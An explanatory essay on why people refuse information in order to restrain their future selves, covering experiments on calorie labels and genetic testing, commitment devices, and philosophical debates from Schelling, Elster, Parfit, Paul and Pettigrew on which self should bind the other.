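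An excuse for not knowing should matter to someone who feels she ought to know. A dieter who asks a friend to hide the dessert menu doesn't need one, because she can give her real reason without embarrassment. So if people refuse information more often when they have an excuse, they are probably not refusing it to restrain themselves. In that case, an experiment with a sheet marked "no information" may also understate how often people avoid facts in daily life, where they can say they were in a hurry.

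Outside the laboratory, people often really are in a hurry. Nordström and colleagues cite surveys of restaurant customers after calorie labels became compulsory. In New York City, 54% had noticed the labels after four weeks. In King County, Washington, 62% of customers at food chains and 30% at coffee chains reported seeing them after 18 months. Wilful ignorance could help explain why such labels have had little effect on what people eat, but customers who didn't notice the labels weren't necessarily avoiding them.

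### Refusing to learn about a fatal disease

The best-known field evidence on refusing medical information concerns Huntington's disease, an incurable degenerative disorder of the nervous system. Nordström and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, in which people at genetic risk tended to avoid the predictive test. Untested people played down their risk, and in major decisions such as whether to marry, have children or retire early, they behaved more like people who had tested negative than those who had tested positive.

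Oster and her co-authors also explain this with optimal expectations. Without a test, a person can believe she is probably healthy and feel less dread, but she then plans for a long life she may not have.

The exerciser who feared that a bad genetic result would end her routine might also refuse such a test, and several of the findings are as consistent with her motive as with dread. People were more likely to avoid testing if independent investigators judged that their symptoms indicated a lower risk. The dread explanation predicts this, but Bénabou and Tirole's model makes a similar prediction, since confident people have more motivation to protect. Both explanations also fit the finding that many people who had avoided the test took it once their symptoms were obvious. By then they had little hope left to preserve, and a belief in future health could no longer keep them to a long-term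 plan.

The untested people's optimism about their risk suggests that they avoid the test out of dread more than self-restraint. Someone who stays untested only to keep up her routine has no need to underestimate her risk, because an accurate estimate was already good enough to keep her going. Their optimism seems more like a source of comfort. The disease is also a poor case for studying self-restraint, since it has no cure and the test reveals no moderate risk that would tempt a person to indulge. The test also has costs of its own, so refusing it doesn't meet the condition that information be free.

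Researchers could separate the two motives more directly by helping people keep up their plans whatever the result, for instance with prepaid exercise classes and a trainer who expects them every week. This support should make people more willing to take the test if they had refused because they feared the result would weaken their resolve, but it should make little difference if they had refused out of dread.

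### How much foresight restraint needs

Roy-Chowdhury's participants seem to have foreseen their temptation well, or even to have overestimated it. Smokers appear to foresee theirs much less accurately. In a field experiment, they predicted that they would abstain more than twice as much as they did.

A fully naive person never refuses information for the sake of self-restraint, but a person can do so without foreseeing her weakness perfectly. The drinker who thought θ was equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9 has an evening self with a β of 0.5. If she believes that this β is anything below 0.75, she expects her evening self to drink if θ is 0.4, and so she leaves the leaflet unread. She can underestimate her weakness by almost half and still make the right choice. If she believes that β is 0.8, she reads the leaflet and expects to abstain if θ is 0.4, but then drinks.

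Partial foresight can also lead people to refuse information they need. Suppose the risk θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7, and she believes that her evening self's β is 0.6. She then expects it to drink at any risk below 0.5. She thinks it will abstain if she stays ignorant, because the average risk is 0.55, but drink if she learns that the risk is 0.4. So she leaves the leaflet unread and expects a payoff of 0. But her evening self is weaker than she believes, with a β of 0.5, and it drinks even without the information. Her expected payoff is actually −1.25, compared with −0.25 if she had read the leaflet.

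Mistakes as large as the smokers' could therefore produce both too little strategic ignorance and the wrong kind. But smokers do not represent everyone who faces the temptation, because someone who correctly foresaw how weak she would be, and so never tried a cigarette, would not be in a study of smokers. The smokers' naivety is evidence against explaining their own ignorance as self-restraint, but it is weaker evidence about people who abstain.

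### The missing test

No experiment appears to have tested Carrillo and Mariotti's prediction directly. The food experiments come closest, but they offered the information when the meal was already on the table, so the self that wanted to eat decided whether to learn it. In the theory for a single occasion, an earlier self refuses the information. The self that wanted to eat also had no reason to stay ignorant to protect later selves, because the choice concerned only one lunch.

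An experimenter could distinguish excuses from self-restraint by offering some people the facts a day ahead and others at the moment of temptation. If most refusals are excuses, they should be rarer a day ahead, as in the dessert example, where the person preferred not to ask at the table but would have preferred to know the day before. They should be more common a day ahead if most are self-restraint, like those of the drinker, who refuses the leaflet in the morning but wants it in the evening.

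A second comparison would test whether people stop refusing information once they can bind their future actions. The experimenter could offer the facts a day before the choice, after telling a random half of the participants that they will be able to fix their choice in advance once they have seen the facts, as the drinker could with the cabinet. People who would otherwise refuse in order to restrain themselves should then accept the information. The experimenter would also have to ask everyone beforehand how harmful they thought the temptation was, to identify those whose current beliefs would lead them to abstain.

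Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that, without the lock, half the participants refuse the facts, and only one in five of them does so for self-restraint. The lock would then reduce refusals from 50% to 40%, and the experimenter would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The Copenhagen experiment had 201 people across three groups. Even with a lock and an earlier offer, a study of that size could easily have missed a minority who refused in order to restrain themselves.

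## Binding actions instead of beliefs, and which self may bind the other

If the drinker can lock her cabinet after reading the leaflet, she no longer has a reason to avoid reading it. The same is true of any earlier self who can learn the facts and then fix what her later self will do. She decides how to act on the facts herself, so Good's proof applies again.

With many devices, she has to commit before she learns the facts. If she locks the cabinet before reading the leaflet, reading it does her no harm because it can't lead her to drink. But she also can't act on it if it shows that drinking is safe, just as Odysseus at the mast couldn't act on anything he heard. The table compares her options when θ is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.4 or 0.9.

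| What the morning self does | Value to her |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.83 |
| Locks the drink away without reading | 0 |
| Reads the leaflet and has no lock | 0.17 |
| Asks a friend only whether θ is 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Reads the leaflet, then locks the drink away if θ is above 0.3 | 0.33 |

Locking the cabinet regardless of the risk is worth less than just reading the leaflet, because she misses the drink even when it is nearly harmless. The friend's answer is worth as much as reading and then locking, and she doesn't have to buy a lock, but only the lock keeps its full value if her evening self then opens the leaflet. Reading and then locking also lets her learn the rest of what the leaflet says, such as which medicines she shouldn't take with the drink.

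The lock has to work, though. Suppose θ is 0.1, 0.4 or 0.9 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the lock fails with probability f. Reading and locking is worth 0.10 − 0.15f, and leaving the leaflet unread is worth 0, so she should read if f is below 2/3. If θ can only be 0.4 or 0.9, no drink is worth having, and any chance of failure is a reason not to read. She should test the lock before she opens the leaflet, because she can't forget what she read if the lock turns out to be broken.

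Ignorance can even do better than a working lock. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9, and there is a one in ten chance that good news in the evening will raise the pleasure of a drink from 3 to 9. She can't specify the news in advance, so she can't build an exception into the lock. If she leaves the leaflet unread and the cabinet open, her evening self abstains on an ordinary evening and drinks if there is good news. Her morning self approves, since 9 is more than the expected harm of 6.5, and the plan is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × (9 − 6.5) = 0.125.

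If she reads the leaflet instead, she gets 0, because she has to lock the cabinet when θ is 0.4 and a celebratory drink only breaks even when θ is 0.9. Fear of the risk keeps her from ordinary drinks but not from an exceptional one, whereas the lock prevents both. She should read the leaflet and use the lock only if the leaflet is worth more than 0.125 to her for other purposes.

The two remedies also differ in what she can undo. She can open an unread leaflet at any time, so ignorance is a weak restraint, but it lets her change her mind if she has a good reason. Once she has read the leaflet, she can't unlearn what it says. A lock with a timer restrains her more, but only until it opens.

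### Why people often cannot bind themselves

People can lock a cabinet to keep themselves out of it, but most of what they want to prevent themselves from doing can't be physically blocked so easily. They would need other people to hold them to their plans, and the law gives them little help. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, points out that a vow had no standing in American law. A person can make a binding promise to someone else, but she can release herself from a promise to herself whenever she likes. She could agree to pay a health farm only if it kept her until she had lost weight, but she couldn't authorise the staff to hold her once she asked to leave. A man who joins the army for the discipline can't walk out, but that is because the army has its own interest in keeping him.

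Even if courts enforced vows, someone would have to bring the case. A lender will pursue a borrower who breaks a contract, but nobody loses anything when a man skips the twenty push-ups he vowed to do. Schelling considers paying informers, which would turn a private resolution into something like criminal law. He also imagines contracts in which a person could not release the other party from its obligations. A clinic could then hold a smoker for thirty days despite his screams, once an inspector had confirmed that he only wanted cigarettes. Many places now keep registers of gamblers who have asked casinos to turn them away, which is close to another of Schelling's ideas.

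Writing the terms of a commitment is harder still. Someone who has arranged to forfeit money if she smokes may later learn that she is terminally ill, or that she is one of the people whom tobacco doesn't harm. A driver who gave up his licence may need to drive in an emergency. The terms should allow exceptions for such cases without releasing someone who merely wants a cigarette. The drinker avoids this problem because she reads the leaflet before she sets the lock. If she could learn the facts only after her last chance to bind herself, she would have to decide in advance what each possible finding would justify.

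Schelling also worries that people would bind themselves under pressure. He describes a Los Angeles judge who offered probation instead of six months in jail to a woman convicted of welfare fraud if she let herself be sterilised. He also asks who could believe that couples had acted voluntarily if they could give up the right to divorce when they applied to marry. People are probably less exposed to this pressure when they restrain themselves through ignorance, since an employer or a judge can check a signed contract much more easily than what someone has avoided finding out. Schelling recommends cautious experiments with enforceable vows and thinks such vows are least dangerous where the government doesn't have to enforce them.

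### How many people want to be bound

Some people want fewer options even when they expect to resist temptation. In the distracting-story experiment from *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) gave 120 people five chances to earn $2 by reporting a number that changed every second. Reading the story, which was about someone else in the room, would cost them one of the five payments. Beforehand, 43 of them (36%) ranked having the story blocked first, having the choice second and receiving the story for certain last. This share fell to 23% when Toussaert counted only preferences that people would give up money or work extra minutes to satisfy.

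These people had judged themselves accurately. Toussaert let most participants choose whether to read the story, regardless of what they had asked for, and only one of the 27 in the larger group who got this choice read it. Only three people in the whole experiment ranked the options as if they were sure to give in.

The others may have wanted to avoid the effort of resisting. Among people who couldn't read the story, 52% answered every prompt correctly, compared with 32% of those who could choose whether to read it. Toussaert treats this as suggestive, because the sample was small and people's own rankings affected which option they got. If resisting takes effort, the drinker may find an unread leaflet on the table tiresome even if she never opens it, and would do better to get it out of the house. But 41 people ranked having the choice first, although only about half as many would pay to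 keep it, so removing temptations for everyone would disappoint some of them.

People can also misjudge how much binding they need. In *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, Ek and Samahita (2022) paid 409 Americans 50 cents for each row of blurred Greek letters they transcribed online. In a second round, YouTube videos popped up before every row. Before that round, participants could offer up to $1 to have the videos removed, and 40% offered something. Nearly everyone had to work with the videos anyway, so Ek and Samahita could compare each person's offer with the earnings that person lost because of the videos. They valued a lost row at 25 cents, because only one of the two rounds would count for payment.

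By this measure, 19% offered too much and 48% too little, and offering too little caused nearly five times as much total loss as offering too much. But these figures depend on a correction for practice. People who got the videos removed completed 2.65 more rows in the second round than in the first, and Ek and Samahita assumed that everyone else would have improved as much without the videos. They had not planned this correction, and it rests on only 26 people. Without it, 29% offered too much and 16% too little.

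Some correction seems right, since people get better with practice. But the shares probably exaggerate how badly people judged themselves, because someone who lost a row through a slip of the mouse also counts as having offered too little. Among everyone who faced the videos, the average offer was 7.5 cents and the average corrected loss was about 5.5 cents. When Ek and Samahita also accounted for whether people found ignoring the videos harder or easier than expected, 17% had offered too much and 24% too little. The published version, *Too much commitment?* (Ek and Samahita, 2023), links the excessive offers to pessimism about working under temptation.

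Field trials with savers in the Philippines show that binding can help people save but can also cost them money. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin studied a bank account that blocked withdrawals until the saver reached a goal. Of the clients offered the account, 28% opened one. After a year, savings among all clients offered the account had risen by about 80% relative to a control group. In a later trial, Anett John found that 55% of the people who took up a savings contract broke its terms and lost money.

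A person can break a commitment contract and still have been right to sign it. Suppose a visit to the gym is worth 2 units to someone's earlier self, and a contract that fines her 0.5 units for not going raises her chance of going from 20% to 50%. She expects to gain 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units from the extra visits and pay 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in fines, so she should sign even though she will fail half the time. In a laboratory experiment, Detkova attributed about a third of commitment choices to this kind of planning for failure. Some of John's savers may have planned this way, but many seem to have known that they had a self-control problem and underestimated it.

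### Binding without a lock or a contract

Someone with no outside help can still adopt a personal rule, like the ones that kept the exerciser in her routine and could keep the drinker from her first drink. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained that such rules depend on how a person interprets her own choices. If she sees tonight's drink as a precedent, she is choosing between a series of evenings with drinking and a series without it.

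In Bénabou and Tirole's 2004 model, one lapse could matter a lot because the person is unsure how strong her will is. Later she will remember what she did better than how tempted she felt, so she will treat a lapse as evidence of weakness. Suppose keeping to a diet today takes 2 units of effort and brings a benefit of 3 later, which she values at 1.5 today because her β is 0.5. If that were all, she would give in. But suppose giving in would also convince her that she has no willpower, so that next month she would abandon a savings plan worth 2. She values the plan at 1 today, which makes keeping to the diet worth 2.5 to her. That is more than the 2 units of effort, so she keeps to it.

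She also avoids finding out how weak her will is by keeping to the diet. Someone with a stronger will would have kept to it too, so she learns little about herself from her success and can go on trusting herself with the savings plan.

A personal rule takes less resolve than resolute choice does, because someone with a rule prefers to keep it when breaking it would lose her more than tonight's drink is worth. But the rule works only if she can recognise a lapse. If she allows herself to drink on special occasions, she can nearly always find one. A clear starting date may help because it also makes a lapse easier to recognise. Schelling (1980), in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, was sure that more people quit smoking on New Year's Day than on any other day, though he added that people also relapse in January.

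So a person with a rule may still have reason to avoid some facts. If the leaflet reported that one drink a week does no harm, the drinker could tell herself that tonight's was the harmless one. A strict rule can also become a burden, because she sees every reasonable exception as a dangerous precedent. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain compulsive behaviour, such as a miser's inability to spend.

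### Which self is the authentic one?

Locks, contracts and rules let one self overrule another, and so does leaving a leaflet unread. So far, the drinker's morning preferences have served as the standard, but her evening self could object that she, not the morning self, has to go without the drink.

Schelling opens his lecture with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has bitten off Captain Ahab's leg, and three sailors hold him down while a blacksmith sears the stump with a hot iron to save his life. Ahab understands what is about to happen and begs them to stop. Schelling at first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards, but he came to doubt that this would prove them right. If someone hurts one person to save another, the survivor's thanks don't show that it was right. Schelling is also not facing the iron himself when he says he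 would choose it.

He concludes that he has no way to weigh an hour of agony against the years of life it saves, just as many economists think nobody can compare different people's pleasure. So he is taking sides when he favours the Ahab who wants to live. He notices that he is similarly biased against people's wish to stay in bed in the morning, because he writes only when he is awake.

Schelling then considers a patient who begs to die every night and is relieved every day that nobody listened. The night self may be in a passing gloom, or the day self may have forgotten how bad the nights are. Schelling suggests that it may be a mistake to look for the one authentic self, because "both selves can be authentic". The problem is then how to be fair to two selves who want opposite things. That seems a better description of the drinker too, because her evening self, though strongly biased towards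 the present, enjoys the drink as much as it expected to.

Schelling reports a proposal by the philosopher Jon Elster for choosing between the two selves. Usually only one self plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which attends only to the present episode, and Elster takes this as a reason to regard the planner as authentic. The drinker's morning self passes this test. But planning ahead shows only that a self is good at getting what it wants. Someone with anorexia may plan her meals carefully to defeat her own hunger, and Schelling mentions that people don't feel their usual sympathy for abstinence in such cases.

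In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster had second thoughts about self-binding, mainly in politics. He had earlier described a constitution as a way for a society to bind itself, like Ulysses at the mast. He came to think that the people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, and that they often write them in a crisis, when their own passions are strong. Both doubts also apply to a single life. An earlier self may make a vow in a burst of enthusiasm, and the later self who has to keep it may care about quite different things.

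### The Russian nobleman

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes such a change in a young Russian socialist. He expects to inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. Years later, he asks her to consent.

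If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give her cigarettes, the friend can refuse her later pleas because addiction impairs her judgment. Parfit stipulates that nothing impairs the older Russian's judgment. Most people think someone of sound mind can release others from promises they made to him, so the wife can consider herself still bound only if she made the promise to somebody else, the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her.

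Parfit claims that the wife's attitude is more plausible on the view that a person's survival consists in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character. These connections can be strong or weak. When few remain, it may be more accurate to speak of an earlier and a later self, much as historians divide a country's past into successive nations. Parfit doesn't think this view proves her right.

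The older man can use the same view to reply. Parfit grants that if someone promises help on behalf of all his later selves, one can plausibly object that he can bind only his present self. The more the older man resembles a different person from the young man, the weaker the young man's claim to decide what happens to property that will be the older man's. The wife may still owe the young man her loyalty, but that doesn't show he was entitled to ask for it.

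The young man could also protect his ideals by refusing to learn. Suppose he thinks that living on the estate would show him whether the peasants could keep the land or would soon lose it to moneylenders, and he thinks there is an 80% chance that they could keep it. By his present standards, giving the land away is worth 10 if they could keep it and −5 if they couldn't, and keeping it himself is worth 0. If he stays in the city and gives the land away, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. If he lives on the estate and keeps his ideals, he gives the land away only if the peasants could keep it, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. But with probability c, life there turns him into a landowner who keeps the land regardless. Living on the estate is therefore worth 8(1 − c), and he should stay away if this is less than 7, which happens when c is above 1/8.

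A conditional promise would give him the full 8. He could ask his wife to let him revoke the document only if the peasants would lose the land. He could then live on the estate without endangering the plan, provided that she can find out whether they would lose it and that living there doesn't change her as well.

### Learning that changes what a person values

Asking his wife to judge works only if the young man can say in advance which discoveries should change the plan. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences make this impossible. Before having a child, for instance, a person can't fully know what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about most. She can't judge the outcome properly by her present preferences, and she doesn't yet have the later ones. Paul suggests that people can instead decide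 based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

Good's theorem, which takes her utilities as fixed, gives no guidance here. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that she take account of the utilities of all her selves, past, present and future. She gives each self i a weight w_i and judges an option a by

Σ_i w_i u_i(a),

averaging over the possible outcomes if she is uncertain.

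Suppose the young Russian is now sure that living on the estate would make him keep the land. Staying away is worth 10 to him now and 10 to the socialist he would remain. Living there is worth 0 to him now and 12 to the landowner he would become. If he gives his present self a weight of w, staying away is worth 10 overall and living there is worth 12(1 − w), so he should go only if w is below 1/6. With equal weights, he should stay away. But if he counts each year of his life as a separate self, and will be a landowner for thirty of the next thirty-two years, his present self gets a weight of 2/32, or 1/16, and he should go.

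So the answer depends on the weights. He could give less weight to selves with whom he has few of Parfit's connections, but the landowner might not accept that reduction. Pettigrew's method also needs a common scale on which the landowner's 12 is more than the socialist's 10, and Schelling doubted anyone could make that kind of comparison. And unless the weights prevent it, a person could do well by becoming someone very easily pleased.

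The case for refusing to learn starts from the idea that valuing something involves wanting to go on valuing it. A person who loves her friends doesn't want to become indifferent to them, even though she would then feel no loss. Parfit quotes a passage from Proust in which the narrator dreads losing the people he loves, and dreads even more that he will one day not mind. Likewise, the young socialist has little reason to take comfort in knowing that he will be a contented landowner. If he cares about the peasants, a change that would make him stop caring is a threat to them, and he can reasonably guard against it as he would against a dishonest trustee.

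But he is judging a life he hasn't seen. A member of a closed sect can use the same argument to refuse every outside book, because he too would regard losing his beliefs as corruption. Schelling imagines a patient who has made a friend promise to let him die in certain circumstances, whatever he says at the time. When those circumstances arise, the patient pleads to live and claims that the self who demanded the promise couldn't have known what he knows now. An earlier self that controls what later selves learn can keep them from ever being able to make that objection.

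One way to separate the two cases is to ask how the change would come about. If the young man would give up his plan because he found that the peasants would lose the land, his present self would want to know. If he would give it up because he had grown used to good dinners, his present self can discount the change in advance. This test works well for facts but less well for the experiences Paul describes, because the young man could not learn from any description of them whether he was about to gain insight or merely adapt to a new life.

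### When every self agrees

These weights would not matter if all of a person's selves preferred the same option, since any positive weights would then favour it. Sometimes they all prefer ignorance, as the drinker's selves can when she faces the same choice every evening, but not when she faces it only once. The patient who might misread her test result is in an easier position, because both her selves want the same outcome.

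When learning changes a person's values, agreement is much harder to get. Whether the young Russian stays in the city and remains a socialist or goes to the estate and becomes a landowner, he will probably be glad of his choice, so his later gratitude can't show him which choice to make. For real agreement, the landowner would have to wish that he had stayed away, or the socialist that he had gone. Some people do regret their conversions, and others regret never having left home, but he would have to know of that regret before he chose, and he can rarely expect to.

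Without agreement, he can look for an arrangement that denies his later self less. He could settle what happens to the land first and live in the country afterwards, just as the doctor records her assessment before she finds out who received the drug. He could also give away only half of the estate. The landowner would still have some reason to complain, but he would keep the other half and be free to learn whatever the country could teach him.
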